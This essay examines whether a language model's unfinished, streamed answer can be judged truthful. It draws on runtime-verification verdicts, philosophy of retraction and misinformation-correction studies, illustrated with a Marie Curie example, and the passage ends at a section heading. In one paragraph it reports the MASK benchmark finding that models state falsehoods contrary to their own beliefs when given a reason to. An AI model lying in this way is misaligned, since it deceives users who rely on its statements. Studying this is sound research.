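# Can the truthfulness of an unfinished answer be judged before it ends?

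## What does it mean to judge an answer before it is finished?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, so during the seconds or minutes they take to answer a question, only the beginning of the answer exists. Judging an answer before it is finished means deciding whether that beginning is true without knowing the words that will follow.

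The writing works as a loop. The model takes in the question together with everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, often by a weighted draw, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. The loop stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. For a question x and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each turn of the loop:

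P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A prefix is the part of an answer written so far, and a continuation is any text that could follow it and complete the answer. A prefix has a great many continuations, and because the model picks each token by a weighted draw, the same prefix can end well on one run and badly on the next. In ordinary generation, the model also can't delete a token once it has written it, so it can only address a mistake by writing more text.

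Waiting until an answer is finished would avoid the difficulty, and OpenAI's programming interface does this by default. But long answers take time, so OpenAI's guide for developers, *Streaming responses*, shows how to print or process the start of an answer while the model is still producing the rest. A sample answer in the guide, a joke about atoms, arrives in twelve pieces, beginning with "Why", "don't" and "scientists". OpenAI warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial completions "may be more difficult to evaluate", and it delivers its own moderation scores only after the full output is available. Moderation is mostly a search for harmful content, but a fact-checker would have the same problem, because people would read the text before it was checked.

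Another reason to start monitoring early is that each token depends on the ones before it, so one mistake can lead to others. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, found that about 37.6% of answers across the settings they tested contained inaccuracies that stemmed from early wrong tokens. Their system therefore checks each sentence as it appears and rewrites a faulty one before later sentences can build on it.

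Other systems use early verdicts to steer the writing, so a wrong verdict changes the text itself. Value-guided decoding, for instance, chooses the next words partly by estimating how the finished answer will score. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) steers summaries by checking each candidate prefix against the source document. In one example, the model is about to call a former goalkeeper "Jeremy", which the document does not support, and a penalty on that prefix changes the name to "Nicky".

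### What the verdict is about

A claim is a statement in the answer that can be true or false by itself. "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" is a claim, but the fragment "Marie Curie won a" is not. Accuracy means that what an answer asserts matches the facts, while honesty means that what a speaker asserts or conveys matches what the speaker believes. Someone who repeats a false date in good faith is honest but inaccurate. It is also possible to be dishonest but accurate, by trying to lie and accidentally saying something true.

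Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to state something false about a known fact, and recorded the statement. Then they asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as its belief. Their test measures honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Judging whether a text is true requires comparing the facts with what the text asserts, which may not be what the model believes. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the figures may differ for later ones, but they show that a good accuracy score cannot be used as a measure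 of honesty.

Inaccurate statements by language models are usually called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an explainer for general readers, defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The research paper behind it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), divides plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors, a division that applies more easily to a complete response than to its first half. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), competing definitions share a structure and differ mainly in what they take as the reference for truth. The reference is the source document for the summaries of Harary and colleagues, and the world for a question about Marie Curie. Both cases are covered if hallucination is defined as content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported, whether or not there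 is any intention to deceive.

Many systems that look for hallucinations while a model is writing use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the products and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token for the likelihood that it belongs to an invented name, date or citation. They chose these details over claims because a name has a clear start and end and a checker can look it up as soon as it appears, whereas a claim usually depends on the rest of its sentence. They point out that an error can still come late in a detail, as in "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02",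 may be wrong.

The common measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, a probe for invented details ranks a pair correctly if it gives 0.8 to an invented date and 0.3 to a genuine one. The best probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.90 on long answers from Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, so an invented detail outscored a genuine one in about nine pairs out of ten. The AUC doesn't determine how high a score should be to set off an alarm, and the number of false alarms depends on that choice.

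### One answer, cut at three points

Here is a short answer, made up for the purpose, in which later words keep changing the standing of earlier ones:

> Marie Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. Her 1911 prize was for physics. Correction: it was for chemistry, and her physics prize came in 1903. She discovered radioactivity, people often say, but Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896.

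The answer is correct by the end. *Marie Curie*, the Nobel Prize organisation's fact page on the 1903 award, lists a quarter share of that year's physics prize and dates Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity to 1896. A companion page on the 1911 award, also titled *Marie Curie*, lists an unshared chemistry prize for the discovery of radium and polonium. The Davidson Institute's *The greatest scientist* (2020) states that nobody else has won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. New awards each October could make that claim outdated, but the latest physics and chemistry prizes went to first-time winners. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) names Francis Halzen, and its companion announcement, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026), names Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai.

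If the answer is cut after "two Nobel Prizes", it still reads as a full sentence, but it is false. John Bardeen won the physics prize twice, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless each won the chemistry prize twice, and Linus Pauling won the prizes for chemistry and peace. The next three words, "in different sciences", exclude all four. They are a qualification, meaning later words that narrow a claim. The word "sciences" is needed to exclude Pauling, since "in different fields" would have included him.

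A cut after "Her 1911 prize was for physics." leaves a complete but false sentence. Later words in the answer retract the claim rather than qualify it, withdrawing it and, in this case, supplying a replacement. A reader who stopped at the full stop, or a program that copied the text at that moment, has the wrong prize and misses the correction.

The last cut comes after "She discovered radioactivity", which could again stand alone and would again be false. The next words, "people often say", attribute the claim to others, so the writer does not assert it. Ren and colleagues similarly treat "some people say" as taking no clear position in their scoring. But an answer that ended at "people often say" would still leave most readers believing that Curie discovered radioactivity, even though it asserted nothing false about it. The answer needs the words "but Henri Becquerel did" to prevent that.

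### Three questions

Somebody who asks whether an unfinished answer is truthful may be asking any of the following.

1. Is a claim already made false?
2. Would the text be truthful if it stopped now?
3. Will the finished answer be truthful?

Take "truthful" to mean accurate, and suppose that an explicit retraction repairs an answer. (On a stricter standard, which counts every falsehood an answer ever asserts, the last column below would read "no" throughout.) The Curie answer then gives these results:

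| Cut after | False claim already made? | Truthful if it stopped here? | Finished answer truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… won two Nobel Prizes" | No, the sentence is unfinished | No | Yes |
| "… in different sciences." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "… was for physics." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "… physics prize came in 1903." | Yes, though withdrawn | Yes | Yes |
| "She discovered radioactivity" | Only the one already withdrawn | No | Yes |

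The first and last rows could be disputed, because they depend on when a claim counts as made. If it counts as soon as the words could stand as a sentence, the answer in the first row asserts a falsehood at "two Nobel Prizes" and corrects it three words later. We therefore need a rule for when a claim is complete before we can judge it. The choice of rule matters in practice, because a filter that treats each prefix as the whole text would delete the first sentence of the Curie answer, which is true.

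The entries in the last column are all the same only because we know how the answer ends. If the model had stopped after "Her 1911 prize was for physics.", every entry in that column would be "no", even the one beside the first sentence, where nothing had gone wrong yet. Answering the third question before the end therefore requires a forecast, which is naturally given as a probability. If 30 of 100 continuations from "physics." would correct the prize and end without an error, the probability is 0.3. This probability might be different for another model continuing from the same words. The first question can be answered with only the prefix, the facts and a rule for when a claim is complete.

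Some systems make mistakes because they treat one guess at the third question as an answer to the first. Harary and colleagues describe earlier steering methods that had the model quickly complete a summary from each candidate prefix and then scored the completed text. When the score was low, these methods could not tell whether the error was in the prefix or only in the guessed continuation, so they penalised prefixes that were still sound.

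In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a similar division for the reasoning a model writes before it gives its result. They labelled each step for whether it introduced something false or unsupported, each prefix for whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong, and each final answer for correctness. For a Llama model, 39% of steps, 59% of prefixes and 73% of final answers were bad. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 14%, 28% and 48%. Part of the spread arises because a chain of 20 or 30 steps has only one final answer, and a single early error can spoil every later prefix. The labels also partly reflect hindsight, because the correctness of the final answer guided the annotation. The researchers removed chains whose labels broke their consistency rules, such as those with a "severe logical epiphany". This may well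 have discarded some chains in which bad reasoning led to a correct answer, where the labels for the reasoning and the final answer differ most sharply.

The third question can be asked without a prefix, when there is no claim to check and nothing to cut short. *HalluTracer* (2026) describes a detector that uses the model's activations before it writes the first token to forecast whether the response will be truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, its AUC was 15 to 29 points higher than HalluGuard's on each of six models, even though HalluGuard scores the complete response. The wide margin may reflect HalluGuard's weakness as much as the forecast's strength. The forecast also covers the response as a whole, so it cannot be used to single out the word "physics".

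## Can truth be defined for part of a text?

Engineers have a similar problem with machines that run for a long time. A web server may run for months, and anyone checking whether it obeys a rule has only the record of what it has done so far. Runtime verification, the study of checking a system while it runs, defines exactly what one can conclude from such a partial record. A program called a monitor reads the record one event at a time and outputs a verdict on the rule after each one.

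*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that monitors conversations with language models in this way. It translates messages into basic statements and checks safety rules against the resulting sequence. A monitor for truthfulness would track events such as "the answer makes a false claim" or "the answer withdraws a claim". Runtime verification relies on somebody being able to recognise these events. It then uses the events in a prefix to determine what can still happen in the finished answer.

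### Good, bad and inconclusive prefixes

A prefix u and a continuation v together make a finished answer, uv. The continuation may be empty, in which case the answer is just u. L is the set of finished answers that meet a given standard, such as "contains no false claims". The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in".

- A prefix u is good if uv ∈ L for every v. The answer will meet the standard whatever comes next.
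- A prefix u is bad if uv ∉ L for every v. The answer will fail the standard whatever comes next.
- A prefix u is inconclusive if uv ∈ L for some v and uv ∉ L for others. The outcome depends on the words still to come.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) describe a logic that gives good prefixes the verdict true, bad prefixes false, and inconclusive prefixes "?". The logic is meant for systems that never stop, so its continuations are infinitely long, but the definitions also work for finite text. The verdict on a good or bad prefix is settled, meaning that no continuation can change it, while the verdict on an inconclusive prefix is open.

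The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a settled verdict is permanent. Suppose u is good and the model adds some words w. If v is any continuation of uw, then wv is a continuation of u, so the answer uwv is in L. Therefore uw is good too, and the same argument works for bad prefixes.

Bauer and colleagues set two requirements for verdicts on unfinished sequences. Impartiality forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation could still lead to the opposite verdict. Anticipation requires a verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. A scheme with only two verdicts can't be impartial, because it has to call an inconclusive prefix either true or false. A fact-checker that labels every prefix "accurate" or "inaccurate" as a verdict on the finished answer will therefore apply some labels too early, even if it has all the facts.

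The verdicts on two claims do not always determine the verdict on a sentence that joins them. Before the first word of the Curie answer, "it will mention Becquerel" and "it will never mention Becquerel" are both open, yet "it will mention Becquerel or it never will" is already true. Replacing the second claim with "it will never mention Pauling" still leaves both claims open, but the joined sentence is then open too. Bauer and colleagues concluded that nobody could define the three verdicts piece by piece. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, found a way to do it, but their method requires the whole set of sequences that would settle each piece, not just a single verdict on it. So a checker that grades claims separately and then combines the grades may miss a verdict that is already settled.

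### A variant for text that ends

Answers end, so one possible future is always that the answer stops now. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of the theory for sequences that end, such as the steps in handling a purchase order. This version splits "?" into two cases, depending on whether the sequence would meet the standard if it stopped now.

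| Verdict on u | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| True | uv ∈ L for every v | Meets the standard now and always will |
| False | uv ∉ L for every v | Fails the standard now and always will |
| Temporarily true | u ∈ L, but uv ∉ L for some v | Would pass if it stopped here, but could still fail |
| Temporarily false | u ∉ L, but uv ∈ L for some v | Would fail if it stopped here, but could still pass |

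One of their examples is the rule that a customer's order can close at most once. After one closure, the rule is temporarily true. A second closure makes it false, and no later step can make it true again.

For an answer, u ∈ L means that the text would be truthful if it stopped now. The verdicts "true" and "false" mean that it is already certain whether the finished answer will be truthful, while the two temporary verdicts leave that open. Bauer and colleagues call the corresponding verdicts for endless systems "presumably true" and "presumably false", but these names are misleading if read as forecasts, because the definitions don't measure how likely any continuation is. When the model writes its end marker, no more text can follow, so a temporary verdict becomes final.

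### Three standards for an accurate answer

We count an answer as making a claim when the sentence ends, or when the whole answer ends if that comes first. We also assume there is room to write more. Near a length limit, there may be no space for a correction, so more verdicts become final.

Under the **every-statement standard**, an answer is accurate only if it never asserts a falsehood, even one it later retracts. In temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences, this is G ¬f, or "always, no false claim".

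If a prefix u contains a completed false claim, the full answer will be false, because any continuation v only adds words and uv still contains the claim. However, no prefix guarantees that the full answer will be true, because any u can be continued by finishing its sentence, if necessary, and adding a false one, such as "Linus Pauling won the physics prize."

Under the **final-text standard**, an answer is accurate if, by its end, it has retracted every false claim it made. In symbols, the rule is G (f → F r), which means that every false claim is eventually followed by its retraction.

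Under this standard, every prefix u is open, meaning neither good nor bad, until the answer ends. One continuation v finishes the current sentence, withdraws every false claim made so far and stops, so uv ∈ L. Another finishes the sentence, adds the falsehood about Pauling and stops, so uv ∉ L.

The rule has the same form as a standard example in runtime verification, that a system must eventually acknowledge every request. Amjad and colleagues show that no prefix determines whether the rule is satisfied, because either endless unanswered requests or endless acknowledgements could follow. They conclude that no monitor would be useful for this rule. That is right for a monitor with three verdicts and a system that never stops. A monitor with four verdicts is still somewhat useful, because it can report whether any false claim is currently uncorrected.

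Suppose an answer passes if it **contains a needed caveat**, written F c ("eventually, the caveat"). Once the caveat appears, the verdict settles as true, because every possible finished answer will contain it. Before then, the verdict cannot settle as false, because a continuation could always supply the caveat. This is the reverse of the every-statement standard. It holds only if the caveat merely has to appear. If the caveat must also still stand at the end, a continuation can always withdraw or restore it, so the verdict cannot settle until the answer ends.

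In Amjad and colleagues' terms, the every-statement standard is a safety property (a prefix can show that an answer fails it), and the caveat standard is a guarantee property (a prefix can show that an answer meets it). If a standard requires both the absence of falsehoods and the presence of the caveat, a prefix can show that an answer fails but never that it passes, because a falsehood could still follow the caveat.

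Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, classify prefixes by which settled verdicts are still possible. They point out that without this classification, developers may write code to handle verdicts that can never occur. For example, a fact-checking system that applies the every-statement standard doesn't need to handle a "confirmed accurate" verdict before an answer ends. Under the final-text standard, it doesn't need to handle an early "confirmed inaccurate" verdict either.

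Some evaluators score answers by the share of their claims that are true, and such scores behave like the final-text standard. Suppose that at most 5% of claims may be false, and one of the first ten is. The rate is 10%, but ten more true claims would lower it to 5%, while ten false ones would raise it to 55%. Unless the number of claims is limited, no prefix determines whether the finished answer will meet the standard. Such a rule is also harder to write down, because, as *SoK* notes, basic temporal logic cannot add up numbers, so a limit on a rate needs a special encoding or a richer language.

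The table below applies the three standards to the Curie answer, taking "in different sciences" as the needed caveat.

| Cut after | Every-statement | Final-text | Contains the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… won two Nobel Prizes" | Temporarily false | Temporarily false | Temporarily false |
| "… in different sciences." | Temporarily true | Temporarily true | True |
| "… was for physics." | False | Temporarily false | True |
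| "… physics prize came in 1903." | False | Temporarily true | True |
| "She discovered radioactivity" | False | Temporarily false | True |
| "… discovered it in 1896." | False | Temporarily true | True |
| The end marker | False | True | True |

The every-statement and final-text standards give opposite final verdicts on the same answer, and we can't choose between them by checking the facts about Marie Curie. The choice depends on whether a correction should make up for an earlier false statement. The final-text verdict also reverses five times before the end marker, so a program that acted on each temporary verdict would keep reversing its decisions.

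### Sentences cut off in the middle

In the first row of the table, the cut after "two Nobel Prizes" is temporarily false under the every-statement standard, because the unfinished sentence would become a false claim if the answer stopped there. This verdict does not arise for purchase orders under a rule that limits how often something may happen. De Giacomo and colleagues list only two possible verdicts for such a rule, false and temporarily true, because each of their events is either complete or absent.

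In English, the words that change what a speaker asserts with a clause often come after it, as "in different sciences" and "people often say" do in the Curie answer. A condition placed after a clause also does this, by limiting the clause to certain circumstances. "Water boils at 90 °C" is false at sea level, but "Water boils at 90 °C if you are about 3,000 metres above sea level" is roughly right. Someone who says the full sentence is linking boiling point to altitude, and never asserts that water boils at 90 °C in general.

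In each case the opening words are the same, but their role in the sentence differs. The string "She discovered radioactivity" can be a whole assertion, the content of a popular belief, or half of a conditional. Until the sentence ends, there may be no fact about which it is, and so no claim to call true or false. We can still ask whether the string would be true as a complete sentence, but that sentence would be a different, shorter text.

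The difficulty of judging an unfinished answer depends partly on word order. The sentence "At about 3,000 metres above sea level, water boils at 90 °C" gives the condition first, so wherever it is cut off, it doesn't suggest that water boils at 90 °C at sea level. An answer is therefore easier to judge while it is being written if its qualifications and attributions come first.

### Truth with an open future

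A related problem in philosophy is whether a prediction can be true or false now if the future is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* traces this problem to Aristotle. One approach, which *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* credits to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is to give such predictions a third truth value, "indeterminate". But in Łukasiewicz's system, joining two indeterminate statements with "or" gives another indeterminate statement, so "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" is indeterminate, even though it seems plainly true.

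Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, restates and extends a theory from 1970 that avoids this result. Time has the shape of a tree. At each moment m, several possible histories h pass through m, sharing a past and differing in their futures. Thomason defines truth in two stages:

1. Pick one history h and pretend that it is the real future. On that assumption, "it will rain" is true at m if rain comes at some later moment on h.
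2. Drop the pretence. A sentence is true at m, without qualification, if it is true at m on every history h through m.

This method, supervaluation, comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. "It will rain or it will not" is true at m because it is true on every history, whether or not it rains on that history. If it rains on some histories and not on others, "it will rain" is neither true nor false. Every statement of the form "p or not p" is therefore still true, even though not every statement is either true or false.

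If the moments are prefixes and the histories are finished answers, Thomason's second stage is the same as the definition of a good prefix. It also gives the same result for the Becquerel example, where the whole was settled but neither half was. In Thomason's examples, however, the sentence is complete and its truth depends on events that have not happened yet. In an unfinished answer about Marie Curie, the facts have been fixed for a century but the wording is still open. Supervaluation can determine whether "this answer will contain a false claim" is already true, but it does not turn half a sentence into a claim.

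Once it has rained, people feel entitled to say that it was true all along that it would rain, but under the theory this was not true beforehand. Thomason's solution uses two moments, the one being judged and a later one whose past we now take as given. Only histories that pass through the later moment count.

When the Curie answer has reached "Her 1911 prize was for physics," the claim "the writer will correct this" is neither true nor false, because only some continuations correct the error. Once the next sentence has corrected it, the claim counts as having been true. These verdicts do not conflict, since they take different amounts of text as given. Training labels made with hindsight, like those of Lu and colleagues, may therefore depend on words that had not been written when a detector would have had to decide.

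### What a reader can conclude mid-sentence

Linguists also use definitions that cover every possible ending, and apply them within a sentence. Schlenker (2009), in *Local Contexts*, uses one to explain presuppositions, the things a speaker takes for granted in using a sentence. "Curie knew that she had won" presupposes that she had won, but "Curie had won, and she knew that she had won" does not, because its first half states it.

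Schlenker's explanation is that readers simplify their task as they go. They start with a set C of possible situations, or worlds, that the conversation has not ruled out. At each point in the sentence they ignore every world that can no longer make a difference, however the sentence ends. A string that completes the sentence is a "good final". Suppose the reader has seen the words a and is about to interpret the next expression. Restricting attention to a set of worlds x is safe if, for every possible next expression d′ and every good final b′,

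a (x and d′) b′ is true in exactly the same worlds of C as a d′ b′.

The smallest safe set is the local context of the next expression, and a presupposition is acceptable if it holds throughout that set.

Suppose C contains three worlds, and "Curie had won" is true in w₁ and w₂ but false in w₃. After "Curie had won, and …", the reader can ignore w₃, because the sentence is false there whatever follows. The reader can't ignore w₁ or w₂, because the rest of the sentence might be true in either world. The whole sentence would then be true there, and a reader who had dropped that world would wrongly count it as false. The local context is therefore {w₁, w₂}. Curie had won in both worlds, so the local context already includes what "she knew that she had won" takes for granted.

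After "Curie had won, or …" the reader can drop w₁ and w₂ instead, since the sentence is already true there. Whatever the second half is, an "and" sentence is therefore false if its first half is false, and an "or" sentence is true if its first half is true.

These results depend on the grammar. Schlenker works with a simplified formal language whose brackets fix how the parts fit together, so a formula beginning "(p and" can only end with a second part and a closing bracket. English has no such brackets. "Curie won alone in 1903 and she won again in 1911" is false because she shared the 1903 Nobel Prize. In the formal language, the first half would be enough to show that the whole sentence is false, but in English the writer could still add "according to one website", which a reader may take to cover both halves.

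Readers also seem able to use later words to interpret earlier ones. In "The bathroom is well hidden or there is no bathroom", the first half presupposes a bathroom, but the sentence as a whole appears not to, because of the second half. A strict left-to-right account predicts that it does. Schlenker therefore defines a second version of local context that uses the whole sentence, and suggests that working from left to right is a preference that readers can overcome with some effort. Linguists dispute how freely they can do so. If Schlenker is right, a checker that makes a final judgment at every word is stricter than human readers.

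### Is the theory trivial?

A sceptic could object that these definitions are empty when applied to language models. A model can follow any text with any other, so "every continuation" includes denials, jokes and announcements that everything so far was fiction. Under the final-text standard, the three-valued verdict is therefore "?" for every prefix of every answer, whether the answer is accurate or invented. The every-statement standard may have the same problem. If a later sentence such as "The paragraph above is an example of a bad answer" can turn an assertion into a quotation, then even a completed false statement doesn't settle the verdict.

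The objection is correct about three-valued verdicts under the final-text standard. It doesn't affect the temporary verdicts, which distinguish the encyclopedia entry from the inventions but describe only the text so far. Anyone who wants more than that can give either of two replies.

One reply is to count only likely continuations. *Runtime Verification* sets a precedent by making a verdict relative to a particular system and counting only the continuations that system can produce. This settles many verdicts if the system can do only a few things. It helps less with a language model, which normally gives every token some probability, although many programs exclude the least likely tokens when choosing the next one. To settle more verdicts, we would have to ignore continuations that are possible but improbable. Suppose only 2% of continuations would correct a false claim, and we ignore any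 outcome with a probability below 5%. The final-text verdict then settles as false, but in one run out of fifty the correction arrives and the verdict turns out to be wrong. Under this reply, settled verdicts are therefore forecasts and are no longer permanent.

The other reply is to hold speakers to what they have asserted. Later words can withdraw an assertion, but they can't change the fact that the speaker made it. "This answer has asserted a falsehood" is a statement about the past, and all possible continuations share that past, so the statement already has a truth value on Thomason's definition. The rules TemporalGuard checks are also about the past, according to *SoK*, and a monitor can evaluate such rules in full after every event.

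This second reply seems stronger for catching false claims, because it needs no forecast and its verdicts are permanent. But the rule that an assertion is complete at the full stop is only a convention. A writer can follow "She discovered radioactivity." with "Or so people say." Under the full-stop rule, this writer has asserted a falsehood and then distanced themselves from it. A checker that waited one more sentence would find an attribution and no false assertion. Waiting longer would avoid more of these false alarms, but readers would see the uncorrected sentence in the meantime, and an attribution could still come after the wait.

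## Does a later correction undo an earlier false statement?

The Curie answer fails the every-statement standard but passes the final-text standard. Which standard to use depends on which effects of a false statement a later correction cancels.

### What a retraction cancels

Philosophers of language study assertion and retraction as acts, things that people do by speaking. MacFarlane (2012), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, describes retraction as the act of saying "I take that back", and proposes a rule for each act. The book is mainly about words such as "tasty", whose truth may depend on who is judging. For plain matters of fact, the two rules amount to these:

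1. Assert something only if it is true.
2. Retract anything you have asserted that is not true.

The every-statement standard counts breaches of the first rule, while the final-text standard counts breaches of the second rule that remain when the answer ends. The Curie answer breaks the first rule and then obeys the second, so only the every-statement standard counts a breach.

On MacFarlane's account, people who assert something take on a duty to answer challenges to it and entitle others to rely on their word. Retraction ends both the duty and the entitlement. Ball describes the timing more exactly in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*. A speaker who asserts something at time t and retracts it at time t′ was committed to it from t until t′ and is free of it from t′ onwards.

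The best argument for the final-text standard is that an essay's author hands over every sentence at once, and can expect readers to take the correction together with the mistake. In Ball's terms, t and t′ are the same moment, so there is no period in which the author vouched for the wrong prize. In a streamed answer, t is the moment when "Her 1911 prize was for physics." appears on the screen, and t′ comes a few seconds later. A human reader may not act on the false sentence in those seconds, but a program that processes each sentence as it arrives could.

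The final-text standard also rewards correction. A model trained on the every-statement standard alone would get no reward for correcting a mistake.

However, an answer could contain ten false claims, end with "I take all of that back", and still pass the final-text standard. It could also withdraw its true claims, since MacFarlane sees nothing inherently wrong with retracting something one still believes. The reader would then have no answer. The standard therefore needs a second test, such as whether the remaining claims answer the question.

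The case for the every-statement standard is that a retraction can come too late or fail to reach the people who need it. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. A woman suggests fish for dinner and then changes her mind, but her companion has already started cooking it. She tries to take back a bet after looking at the weather forecast, and he replies "Too late". Heather promises Jack that she will repair his car, then takes the promise back in a later conversation with Jonah. Jack is still entitled to expect the repair because the retraction never reached him.

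Bussière-Caraes and colleagues conclude that a retraction is a proposal to undo the earlier act, and that the other people in the conversation can accept or refuse the proposal. A reader who closed the window after "physics." is in the same position as Jack. MacFarlane accepts part of this point, and adds that speakers may still be morally accountable to people who relied on an assertion before learning it had been retracted.

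The damage can also spread through repetition. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that an assertion permits others to repeat the claim and to refer any challenge back to the original speaker. Ball, who quotes Brandom, objects that somebody who repeats a lie was never entitled to do so, even if they deserve no blame. On either view, a student who copied "physics" into an essay has passed on a false claim, and the correction in the original answer does not change the essay.

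A speaker can retract a statement without having been at fault for making it. In MacFarlane's example, a speaker has good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch and says so, then takes it back after learning by phone that Jack has broken his leg. This excuse seldom applies to a language model that corrects itself one sentence later, because the model has usually received no new information in between. It would apply if the model had run a search between the two sentences.

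A retraction can also leave conclusions drawn from the retracted claim without support, as Bussière-Caraes and colleagues point out. Suppose the Curie answer had continued "so both of her prizes were for physics" before correcting the 1911 prize. To meet the final-text standard, the answer would then have to withdraw two false claims, and a checker would have to notice that the correction explicitly covered only one.

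Some philosophers reject MacFarlane's second rule. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues cite Teresa Marques, who argues that a 75-year-old woman need not retract the claim she made at five that bubblegum ice cream is the tastiest. They also cite experiments in which Markus Kneer found evidence against a general duty to retract. These disputes matter less for a chatbot's answer, where the claim concerns a fixed fact and the reader is still there to receive the correction.

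### What readers keep after a correction

If readers dropped a false claim as soon as they saw the correction, the final-text standard would describe fairly well what they took away from an answer. Experiments show that they often don't. In the standard design, which *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* sets out, people read a report about an event such as a warehouse fire. Some read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and later that they did not. Others read the claim without the correction, or never see the claim. All of them then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers measure how far the answers rely on the liquids. The typical result is

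reliance with no correction > reliance after a correction > reliance if never told

The first difference is the benefit of the correction. Psychologists call the second the continued influence effect, and it can appear even in people who remember and accept the correction.

Some of these experiments put the correction in the same text as the claim. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a fictitious news report about a waterworks that shut down after many fish died. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and later said there was no evidence against the company. The researchers asked readers how they understood the event after the claim and again after the retraction, then measured how far the readers still agreed with the claim. The researchers also varied whether a journalist or a less credible blogger made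 each statement.

In an experiment by Hey and colleagues, a more credible source made a claim more influential and a retraction more effective, but only when readers knew the source before reading the statement. Hey and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people fit a claim into their picture of an event as they read it, and then revise that picture incompletely. If so, a false sentence in a streamed answer has already shaped the reader's understanding by the time the correction appears. But the claim and the retraction came from different people, whereas a chatbot corrects itself. Readers might find a self-correction more convincing because it is an admission, or they might trust both statements less.

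Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, placed the correction in a second short passage and tracked the eye movements of 74 readers. Retractions took more effort to read, which suggests that people noticed them. Readers went through the passage faster when the correction repeated the original claim before rejecting it. Earlier studies found that such reminders make corrections more effective, so "I wrote physics, but it was for chemistry" may work better than "Correction: it was for chemistry".

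The standard task comes closest to text that appears gradually. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes it as 10 to 15 statements shown in sequence, with the false one early and its correction later. But each statement appears all at once. None of these three designs shows a sentence word by word, so they don't test whether the false version has any lasting effect on a reader who sees "She discovered radioactivity" a second before "people often say".

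How well a correction works depends on what researchers measure and when. *You don't have to tell a story!* found that corrected misinformation still had a "small but reliable effect" on people's reasoning. The effect of corrections also fades. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested about 600 people and measured their reliance on misinformation on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect of corrections, given as partial eta squared, was 0.49 for people tested immediately and 0.07 for people tested after a delay. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by other factors. Both figures average over claims that people had seen earlier and claims that they saw only in the correction.

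When researchers ask directly about belief, corrections look more successful. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* compared people who saw false claims, fact-checks, both or neither. Their average belief in the claims was as follows, with higher numbers meaning stronger belief:

| What people saw | Tested at once | Tested after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
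| The fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| The claim and the fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

People who saw neither the claim nor the fact-check averaged 4.29. Those who saw both averaged lower, even after the delay, so on this measure the correction more than cancelled the claim's effect. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a person can reject a claim when asked about it and still use it when explaining an event.

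The false sentence in the Curie answer probably does less lasting harm than the false claim about flammable liquids. Its correction supplies a replacement, and *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that replacements weaken the misinformation's influence, although they seldom remove it. The field of the prize also doesn't explain anything else in the answer, whereas the liquids explain the fire. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that retracted misinformation may persist only when it fits with the other information people have, which could explain why studies of impressions of a person have had mixed results. So for someone who reads to the end, the final-text standard is roughly right about a simple factual error, but it is less reliable when the false claim is the cause that explains the other events in a story.

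### Reading a part with the rest

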